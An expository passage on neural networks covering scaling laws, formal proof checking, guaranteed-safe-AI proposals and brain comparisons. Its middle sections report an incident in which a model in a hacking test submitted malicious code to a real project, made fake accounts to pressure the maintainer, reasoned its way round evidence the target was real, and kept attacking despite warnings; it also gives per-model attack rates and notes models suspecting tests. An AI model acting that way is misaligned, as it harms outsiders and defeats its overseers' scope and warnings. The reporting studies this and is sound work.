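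Proofs about a single run of a network are much easier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Anthropic and its partners tested it on a model with 400 billion weights. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) took about 17 seconds. A customer could use it to check that a company hadn't secretly switched to a cheaper model. But a safety requirement has to hold for every input, and this proof covers only one and can be valid even if the reply is harmful.

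### Predictable averages and unpredictable conduct

Some things about large networks are easy to predict without any proof. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula for their loss, the average error in predicting the next token:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. If both numbers are ten times larger, it gives 1.81. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token then rises from about one in seven to about one in six. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

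A forecast like this contains very little information about how a model will behave. If one model does something terrible in one conversation out of a million and another never does, their average losses may be the same to several decimal places. The formula also covers only the first stage of training, before companies train a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to predict what a model will do, even for people who can question it directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*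 (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's report on the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident to find out what the attack depended on. On a long task, software regularly replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. A simulator made up the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they gave the model the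 same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

After about four additions of extra information, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it went on attacking in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Of the six other models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

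Anthropic's own replays suggest that the same information could have a large effect on Mythos 5 or almost none, depending on when the model received it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning in the notes before the attack began cut the share of runs in which the model started the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and clear evidence that the developers were real raised this to only 5%. Someone who had tested only the early warning would have concluded that warnings mostly work.

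Mythos 5 often justified the attack on the grounds that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such files. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it arises because training puts too much weight on completing tasks, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect.

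To see whether the problem was wider, they built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs in which it tried |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

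Even these figures are risky to use as predictions. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the main reasons in its written reasoning were practical obstacles, so it might attack if the task were easier. The newer Claude models wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which could explain some of their improvement. Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and nobody knows what it would have done otherwise. All the scenarios were hacking challenges, so the rates may be very different in other kinds of work.

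A rule-based system could also harm an outsider because its programmers had left out a case. But it would have no separate way of answering ethical questions that could contradict the rules it acted on. A language model can say one thing about a situation and do another when it is in it, so people have to test the two separately.

### Letting a network propose and a checker decide

Even if people can't predict what a network will produce, they can check each result before they use it. A network is good at finding promising candidates, and a symbolic program can accept or reject them by fixed rules. This works well for mathematical proofs. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann points out that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. People then need to trust only the checker,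 which is a small program.

Lean is the best-known program for checking mathematical proofs. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small central program, the kernel, accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had first proved in 1995. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days and proved about 29,500 smaller theorems along the way.

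Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude used the method to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which came to more than 250,000 pages when Alpöge tried turning it into ordinary text. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press, for *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), that the computer was much pickier than he was, but that he didn't yet understand why the theorem was true. So people can be sure of a result whose proof none of them can follow, whereas Eurisko's makers could read its rules but not foresee what they would do.

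The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but it can't check that the statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 (2 − 3 = 0), so a careless statement about natural numbers may be true for an unexpected reason. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program compared the statement with the one in Mathlib, the mathematicians' shared library. For the Riemann hypothesis, Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that the Mathlib Initiative and the organization that develops Lean reviewed the code and were confident that the proof was correct.

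The checker can also be wrong. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in Lean's kernel that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in the summer of 2026. This is a much smaller worry than an unreadable network, because people can inspect a small kernel, repair it and recheck the old proofs.

### Proofs about ordinary software

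The same division of labor works for computer programs. Proving that software meets a specification used to take so much work that people did it only for the most critical parts. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and a partner called Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

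The libraries already had "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into precise specifications and then wrote proofs, which a checker called Rocq accepted or rejected. Where a library had a bug, Claude fixed it and proved the new version correct. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), far too many for anyone to read. That is an average of about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points (the places where a test can feed in data). Rice's theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving things about particular programs.

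These proofs cover inputs that no test would have reached. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a bug in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee applies only to inputs under 64 MB and to programs that do one thing at a time, running on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. The proofs show that a program exits normally, without crashing or misusing memory, but not that its output is correct, so an image decoder that produced the wrong picture could still pass.

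A later Anthropic experiment measured how much harder such errors are to find. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 old "logic bugs", in which a program breaks a rule it should follow but may not crash. In one method, Claude Mythos 5 tried to prove informally, in words, that the code was correct, and looked for where the proof failed. It found all 21 bugs when the researchers gave it the rule to check, but only 8 when it had to work out the rule from the code. Memory of old bug reports can't easily explain the gap, since the model and the bugs were the same both times. Stating the rule also showed the model roughly where to look, so the comparison exaggerates the difficulty of writing specifications. Still, the model was much better at checking a rule than at working out which rule the programmers had meant.

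### A planner for a robot

Robots need a looser form of the same partnership, because no checker can prove that a gripper won't drop a block. A team at Tufts University tested robots on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack one piece at a time without ever putting a larger piece on a smaller one. Their hybrid used neural networks to recognize things and a symbolic planner to choose the moves. They compared it with two vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, quotes these results:

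| Task | Hybrid | Best purely neural model |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% |
| Four blocks, not seen in training | 78% | 0% |

The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. Its success with four blocks is more interesting, because the puzzle's rules are the same for any number of blocks, so a planner that has them can apply them to a bigger stack. But the comparison favors the hybrid, because symbolic planners have solved this kind of puzzle since the 1960s. Marcus takes the experiment as support for hybrids in general, but he acknowledges that this one was purpose-built and that people would want a system that could work out for itself what each situation needs.

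A correct planner always solves the puzzle, so most of the failures (5% with three blocks and 22% with four) presumably came from recognizing and moving the blocks, which a proof that the plan is legal doesn't cover. Three blocks take at least 7 moves and four take at least 15. If every move were equally risky, a 95% success rate over 7 moves would imply about 90% over 15, so the four-block task was probably harder for reasons beyond its length.

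### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed using checkers of this kind to control powerful AI. Szegedy, who had helped discover adversarial examples, and Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex, were among the authors. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
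- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI's behavior meets the specification if the world model is right.

For example, a neural network might control an insulin pump (the numbers here are made up). In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by between 1 and 3 points, and the specification requires that blood sugar never fall below 4. If the patient's level is 10 and the network proposes a dose of d units, the level falls to 10 − 3d in the worst case, which is at least 4 only if d is 2 or less. The verifier therefore accepts a dose of 2 and rejects 3. Nobody has to interpret the network or predict what it will propose, and an adversarial example can't make the verifier accept a larger dose.

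Now suppose the patient has just been for a long run, and each unit lowers blood sugar by 4 points. A dose of 2 units takes the patient's blood sugar down to 2, which is dangerous. Every step of the proof was correct, but it relied on a wrong world model. A dose of 0 would also have satisfied the specification, which didn't require high blood sugar to come down.

Andrew Dickson made this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that a proof is about symbols, and that no one has models of biology or human society accurate enough for a proof about them to guarantee anything in the real world. Even with a good model, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions precisely. Defenders can reply that they don't need an exact model. The insulin pump model already allows for a range of effects, and a more cautious proof could allow for a wider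 range or show only that harm is very unlikely. Engineers already design bridges and aircraft using models with safety margins.

That reply is good for insulin pumps but much weaker for an AI that does general work. A cautious model of everything such an AI might affect would rule out nearly every action, since almost any action could somehow lead to harm. A precise model would be enormous and would run into Byrnes's dilemma about tires again. If a program had to learn the model, people would have to check something about as hard to read as the AI itself.

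Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into the proposal through a program called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA later dropped its plan to fund a new organization that would train AI for the purpose, and concentrated on mathematical tools for writing and checking specifications. That choice looked sensible in 2026, when general-purpose models turned out to be able to write enormous proofs without special training programs. The world model and the specification now need more work than the verifier.

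This limit applies to both traditions and is older than the current networks. In a passage that MIRI quotes, John Fox, who worked on the safety of medical expert systems, wrote in 1993 that the soundness of a formal guarantee "can only be as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate" the hazards. He added that every real system is more or less "open", meaning that it operates among events nobody can fully monitor or predict. Fox was writing about software that people designed by hand, in which every statement had a precise meaning.

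The specification "send nothing outside the simulated network" would have stopped the attack by Mythos 5. It is easy to state, and an ordinary barrier around the test could have enforced it without any theorem about the model. But it would also rule out every task that needs the internet. Those tasks would need a specification closer to "do not attack anyone who isn't part of the exercise", which a verifier could apply only with a world model that identified who was real. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence about who was real, but its reasoning about this still went wrong.

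## How artificial neurons and their training differ from the brain's

Since people can prove so little about large neural networks, some look for clues in the brain, which is also a network that learns from experience. How much they can learn from it depends partly on how alike the two are. The comparison goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls their framework "complete rubbish" and says nervous systems aren't wired like that at all.

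### Signals and cells

A biological neuron receives signals on branching fibers called dendrites. When stimulated enough, it sends a short electrical pulse, or spike, down a longer fiber called the axon. At the axon's tips, the spike releases chemicals that make the next cells more or less likely to fire. The junctions between cells are called synapses, and a synapse's strength roughly corresponds to a weight in an artificial network.

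An artificial unit outputs a single number, which people usually compare to a neuron's firing rate. The comparison works well for some cells, such as a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the more the animal's body stretches. Cobb uses this neuron to show the graded response that on-or-off units leave out. He is right about Rosenblatt's threshold units, but the ReLUs and smooth units of later networks also give graded outputs.

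The bigger omission is timing. Two spikes that reach a cell together can have a different effect from the same two spikes a moment apart, and a firing rate doesn't record the difference. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers as especially unlike brains in this respect, because they have no internal dynamics and can't tell time. A transformer receives the words of a prompt in order, but has nothing that corresponds to the time between them.

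One way to measure how much an artificial unit leaves out is to count how many it takes to imitate one real neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a neuron would fire. A network with a single hidden unit almost perfectly imitated a textbook model neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets them fade, and fires at a threshold. Ordinary networks failed to imitate a detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, the brain's outer layer. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 units each. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. The researchers' own institute, ELSC, estimates in *In the Spotlight* that one real neuron is equivalent to about 600 to 900 artificial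 ones.

Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapses whose effect depends on the voltage around them. They let neighboring inputs on a dendrite strengthen each other, so the cell does more than add up its inputs. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer could imitate the cell. Human neurons seem to be even more complex. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size imitated models of human cells less accurately than models of rat cells.

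These results show that a real neuron is not much like a single artificial unit, but the figure of 600 to 900 is easy to overinterpret. The target was a simulated neuron, and a failed search for a smaller network doesn't prove that none exists. A system can also be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Predicting exactly how a drop of water splashes, for example, would take a large network too. ELSC acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how much of a neuron's computing capacity the brain uses.

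### Wiring, chemistry and lifelong change

According to Quanta Magazine, the human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The largest language models have many trillions of weights, so the numerical gap is no longer enormous. But an artificial network typically repeats a few kinds of unit, whereas neurons differ in shape, length, speed and the chemicals they release. A neuron also normally either excites other cells or inhibits them, while a weight can change sign during training. In the fever-and-cough example, training moved the weight for cough from −0.4 to 0.2, which would be like an inhibitory connection becoming excitatory.

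AI has borrowed some of the brain's wiring. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that a cat's visual system passes signals through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details. Convolutional networks, the standard design for recognizing images before transformers, use a simplified version of this arrangement. But brain areas also constantly send signals back to earlier areas, while a transformer runs through its layers in one direction and feeds back only its output.

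Brains also have neuromodulators, slow-acting chemicals that spread over wide areas and change how whole circuits behave for seconds or minutes. A programmer can crudely imitate them by raising or lowering the learning rate of a whole network, so the neurobiologist Mac Shine was a little too pessimistic when he told Quanta Magazine that "you would have no idea where to put that" in a neural network. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University is looking for better equivalents, and found in preliminary work that networks learned better when their units fired at different rates.

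Brains keep learning, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed once a company releases it. This is the difference users are most likely to notice. The model can use what is in its prompt or its notes, as Lake and Baroni's network did with new miniature languages, but this doesn't change its weights. Further training is risky because learning a new task can destroy what a network learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. People forget things too, but learning to ski doesn't erase their ability to read. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) list catastrophic forgetting among four critical challenges for AI modeled on the brain.

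### Data and energy

Children hear at most about 100 million words while learning a language. A model trained on a trillion words, a modest number by current standards, gets at least 10,000 times as many. These counts somewhat overstate the difference, since a child also learns by seeing, touching and moving things, and is born with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. However, the model's text covers far more subjects than any child learns about.

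The brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Google researchers estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 370 times as much, and GPT-3 is far smaller than today's models. But a company can copy a trained model and use it millions of times, while every person has to learn from the beginning. A model may even use less energy than a brain on a single task. In 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and most people would need longer than that to write the reply.

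Leo Kozachkov, a researcher at IBM, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that it isn't clear what counts as the brain's training. It could be one lifetime or the whole of evolution. So although the brain uses little power, no single ratio describes how much more efficient it is than an artificial network.

### Crick's objection

Brains and neural networks both learn largely by changing the strengths of connections. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a neural pathway gets stronger with use, an idea often summarized as "neurons that fire together, wire together". A synapse could follow such a rule using only the activity of the two cells it joins. Backpropagation needs information from elsewhere in the network, and the biologist Francis Crick doubted that brains could supply it in his *Nature* article *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989).

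The XOR network shows where the difficulty lies. To correct a weight leading into the hidden unit h₂, backpropagation multiplied three numbers: the error at the output, the weight from h₂ to the output, and the input. A synapse has direct access only to the input. The other two numbers belong to the far end of the neuron's own axon, and there are two obvious ways for them to get back:

- They could travel backwards along the axon. Material does move in that direction, but according to Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, it is slower than ordinary signals by orders of magnitude.
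- A second set of fibers could carry the error back. Each return connection would then need the same strength as the forward connection it mirrors, and the two would have to stay equal as learning changed them. The cortex has plenty of return connections, but neuroscientists don't believe that they match this precisely.

Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Another difficulty is that a computer runs the network forwards and then separately works backwards through it, whereas neurons have no obvious pause between processing signals and learning from them.

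### Random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the return connections don't need to match the forward ones. Backpropagation sends the hidden units the signal Wᵀe, where W holds the forward weights and e is the list of errors (correct output minus actual output). They sent Be instead, where B is a set of fixed random numbers. About half of these numbers probably have the wrong sign at first, but the forward weights adapt to them during training.

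A chain with one input, one hidden unit and one output is enough to show why. Suppose the input and the correct output are both 1, both weights start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the random feedback weight is −0.5.

1. The output is 0, so the error is 1. The hidden unit receives the signal −0.5 × 1, which moves the first weight to −0.05. The second weight stays at 0 because the hidden unit was silent.
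2. The hidden unit now outputs −0.05 and the error is still 1. The second weight changes by 0.1 × 1 × (−0.05) = −0.005, and the first falls to −0.1.
3. Both weights are now negative, so their product is positive. The output has risen to 0.0005.

After many repetitions both weights come close to −1, and the output is right. The second weight has taken on the sign of the feedback weight, so the hidden unit now receives a signal that points the same way as the one backpropagation would send. In larger networks the two signals start roughly at right angles and move closer together, though they never match exactly.

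In simulations on a standard test with handwritten digits, the random method got 2.1% wrong and backpropagation 2.4%. The random method still matched backpropagation after the researchers removed half of the connections in each direction, and a version with simplified spiking neurons got 1.8% wrong. The method does much worse on harder problems. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and others, including Lillicrap, found that it fell far behind backpropagation on ImageNet. It therefore answers Crick's point about exact matching, but it may not explain how a brain learns anything difficult.

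### Letting activity change first

*Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020), a review co-written by Hinton, argues that neurons' ordinary activity could carry the error signal. For example, a neuron might fire 10 times a second when an animal makes a guess and 12 times a second once it gets feedback about the right answer. The difference, +2, would determine which way the neuron's synapses change, so no separate error signal would be needed. The review draws on earlier models and findings and reports no new experiment.

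In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) took a similar idea further. In their scheme, the neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and only afterward the synapses change to make that activity more likely next time. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury.

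Suppose one hidden neuron with activity h produces both expectations, and that all three weights are 1, so the bear expects sound 1 and smell 1. The outcome is sound 0 and smell 1. The hidden neuron settles where the total mismatch is lowest:

E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(0 − h)² + ½(1 − h)²

The first term is the mismatch with the sight of the river, the second with the sound and the third with the smell. The minimum is at h = ⅔. At that point the sound is lower than expected, so its weight falls. But a hidden activity of ⅔ now predicts too little salmon, so the weight for smell rises to compensate. Backpropagation sees no error in the smell and leaves that weight alone, even though it is also reducing the hidden neuron's activity. With learning rates chosen so that both methods lower the expected sound equally, one step gives:

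| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| After settling first | 0.78 | 0.96 |

In simulations, this method learned faster than backpropagation when it got one example at a time, and it forgot less when switching between two tasks. Brains face both situations. Song and colleagues also reproduced results from earlier experiments on people and rats. In one, people learned to resist a push in one direction when the screen was blue and in the other direction when it was red. If they then felt the "blue" push on a red screen, they behaved differently the next time the screen was blue. The settling network did the same, because the push activated its hidden neuron for the blue situation. Backpropagation couldn't reproduce this result, because it doesn't change the weights leading out of an inactive unit.

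This evidence is indirect because Song and colleagues recorded no new brain activity, and more abstract models had already explained some of the same data. Their networks also use matching forward and backward weights, which Crick objected to. Song and colleagues reply that the weights could grow to match if synapses slowly decay, and that exact symmetry generally isn't necessary.

### Error signals in mice

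For a long time, all the positive evidence came from models like these. In several models, including one in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017), neurons received feedback in a separate part of their dendrites to keep it from mixing with incoming information. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for such feedback signals in living animals in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*.

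Nobody knows what an individual neuron contributes to an ordinary skill, so nobody knows which way it should change as the skill improves. The researchers solved this by assigning the neurons' roles themselves. In each of six mice, they picked two groups of four or five neurons and used their activity to control a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in the first group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the second turned it away. The mice got a sugary reward when the pattern reached the target, and they improved within a week.

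The two groups received opposite signals, whereas a chemical like dopamine, which sends much the same signal to many cells, would have affected both alike. When the pattern moved towards the target, the dendrites of the first group were more active than expected from the activity of their cell bodies, and those of the second group were less active. When the pattern moved away, the reverse was true. In further experiments, activating inhibitory cells that quiet the dendrites abolished the signals and disrupted learning. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, and Mark Harnett, who led it, told MIT that it was the first biological evidence of learning from neuron-specific signals in the cortex.

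The experiment is good evidence that brains can send different instructions to neighboring neurons, which many neuroscientists had doubted. It is weaker evidence for backpropagation. The signals followed the change in the error, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals come from, or whether they guide changes in the synapses or just help with the current task. Quieting the dendrites also made the neurons less active overall, which could have hurt learning in other ways. And because the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, the experiment doesn't show an error passing back through several layers, which is what backpropagation was invented to do.

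*Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex* reports that neurons in several regions come to represent errors in expected reward as the mice learn. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata associated with action, correction, and learning*, mice had to lick at a spout that had moved, and activity in the dendrites reflected their attempts to correct a miss. Some activity that looks like a teaching signal may therefore be part of the next movement.

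Theorists are still proposing circuits that could let the brain do something like backpropagation. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, simulated a cortex in which some neurons represent things and others represent errors, with connections based on a macaque's visual system. The circuit closely approximates backpropagation without separate phases for using and correcting the network. In their simulations, models that compute errors within the dendrites stopped working with more than two brain areas. Experimenters have found cells in people, monkeys, mice and birds that respond to mismatches, which fits the idea of error neurons, but nobody has yet tested this circuit in an animal.

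### Superficial likeness or shared principle

The people Quanta Magazine interviewed mostly consider the likeness between networks and brains superficial. Tomaso Poggio, a founder of computational neuroscience, calls artificial neurons "caricatures" of real ones, and the evidence supports him about the parts themselves. Some interviewees also drew conclusions about ability. Ramaswamy said that networks have "no way to reason" as a brain does, and thought that adding biological detail would help a great deal. But networks without such detail now solve Math Olympiad problems, so a system can evidently reason well without being built like a brain.

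The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, accepts that networks and brains differ greatly, and looks for a likeness at a more general level. Associationism is the old view that animals and people learn by gradually strengthening and weakening associations, as Pavlov's dogs did between a bell and food. An influential formula for such learning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, changes the strength of every signal that is present by

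learning rate × (what happened − what all the signals together predicted)

This is essentially the perceptron rule. It also explains blocking, a surprising effect that psychologists found in rats in the late 1960s. If a bell already predicts food perfectly and a light then comes on with the bell, the prediction is still right, so the error is 0 and the animal learns nothing about the light.

Rothschild argues that modern AI uses the same kind of learning to a surprising extent. Language models learn by correcting their guesses about missing words, and image generators by correcting their guesses about the noise added to a picture. A chess program gets only a win or a loss as feedback, after dozens of moves, so it learns to predict how promising a position will look later and corrects those predictions as the game goes on. Critics used to say that associations were too weak to explain structured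 thought, but Rothschild thinks this argument has nearly collapsed.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that learning from correct answers doesn't happen in nature, where animals such as squirrels have no teacher to provide them. Rothschild replies that experience can supply the answers. Each moment shows whether the brain's last prediction was right. Dopamine signals in mammals track errors in predicted reward, much as the chess program's method does.

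He asks what AI would teach us about human learning if it turned out to be a good model of it, but leaves open whether it is. He also says that error correction works only inside carefully designed networks, and that people may be born with some understanding of number, space and other minds. Still, he makes a stronger case that gradual error correction can produce sophisticated abilities than that human abilities developed that way. Even if children and language models both learn by correcting their errors, this general likeness doesn't explain practical differences, such as why children need far fewer words.

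## How closely network representations match brain recordings

Neural networks and brains have different parts and learn differently, but they could still represent things in similar ways, just as a vinyl record and a digital file can hold the same song. Researchers test this by comparing a network's activations with recordings of brain activity, and they usually report the result as a brain score.

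### Calculating a brain score

The standard method has five steps:

1. Researchers show the same images or sentences to a network and to people or animals. They save the network's activations at one layer. They record the brain with electrodes or with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity.
2. They set some of the items aside for testing.
3. With the remaining items, they look for the weights that best predict the recording at each place in the brain from the network's activations a₁, a₂ and so on. The prediction is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b, the same kind of sum that a single artificial unit computes. Researchers call this a linear map.
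4. They keep the weights fixed, predict the recordings for the test items, and calculate the correlation between predicted and real recordings. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.
5. They divide this correlation by the noise ceiling, which is an estimate of the best correlation that any model could achieve. The ceiling is below 1 because recordings are noisy, and a brain's response varies even when the same picture appears twice.

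Suppose the correlation is 0.45 and the ceiling is 0.60. The score is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, or 75%. The share of variation that a prediction explains is the square of the correlation, so the network explains about 20% of the variation in the recordings (0.45² ≈ 0.20), not 75%. The most any model could explain is 36% (0.60² = 0.36), and the network explains about 56% of that (0.20 ÷ 0.36). Some researchers report this last percentage instead of the score, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

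The score also doesn't show that the network and the brain work the same way. A layer may have thousands of activations, and the linear map can rely on a few of them while the rest correspond to nothing in the brain. If two properties of the items usually occur together, a network that represents one can also predict neurons that respond to the other.

### Image networks and the visual cortex

The best-known early success came from Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognizing objects. The animals saw 5,760 images of objects such as chairs, faces and boats, in many positions and against unrelated backgrounds.

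The researchers then tested almost 6,000 small convolutional networks on the same images. Networks that recognized objects better also tended to predict the IT recordings better. The correlation was 0.55 among randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among designs the researchers had optimized for recognizing objects, without using brain data. A larger network they built this way predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation at a typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its middle layers were good at predicting recordings from V4, an area that comes before IT.

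Yamins and colleagues tested whether their network matched IT only because both sort images into categories. They compared it with a hypothetical model that was given every image's correct category, and their network predicted IT better. The match therefore included something about how objects look as well as what they are.

According to *STSBench*, later studies found that early layers predict V1, the first visual area of the cortex, while later layers predict V4 and IT. Stacking layers alone doesn't produce this order. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, most trained networks matched V4 at a later layer than V1, but an untrained network with the same design matched both at the same layer. Networks trained on a few of the study's tasks, such as finding edges or solving jigsaws, also matched both at the same layer.

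### The case against vision scores

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) accept that networks predict brain activity well but deny that this makes them good models of human vision. They repeat another paper's example of a digital clock, which can predict the time on a mechanical clock perfectly though its mechanism is completely different.

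They also describe an experiment in which this happened with a network. Researchers added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, whose position indicated the object's category, and the network learned to classify the photographs by the patches. They then compared the network with macaque IT using a method that checks whether two systems treat the same pairs of images as similar. When categories that were similar in IT had patches in nearby positions, the network matched IT about as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

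Nobody would put such patches in a real test, but ordinary photographs contain similar shortcuts. If a picture has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people usually say it shows a cat, while many networks classify it as an elephant. Because shape and texture nearly always go together in nature, a network that relies on texture can predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape, and a brain score can't reveal the difference.

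The data behind the scores were also limited. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks, based its IT scores on recordings from just three monkeys at the time. One network ranked in the top ten on one set of V1 recordings, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another, with a score of 0.245.

Bowers and colleagues want more controlled experiments, in which researchers change one property of an image and see whether people and networks respond alike. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes such a test with objects made of several parts. When the researchers kept the same parts but moved one from above another to below it, people changed their classification and the network did not. The network had apparently learned to use which parts were present but not how they were arranged.

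In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) reply that the critics offer no better model and that testing one phenomenon at a time fragments the subject. They would rather add more comparisons to the shared ranking. This is a reasonable defense of networks as the leading models of vision, and a model that can't process a photograph is hard to compare with them. But the leading model can still be a poor one, and combining many tests into one score hides the particular failures that Bowers and colleagues consider most informative.

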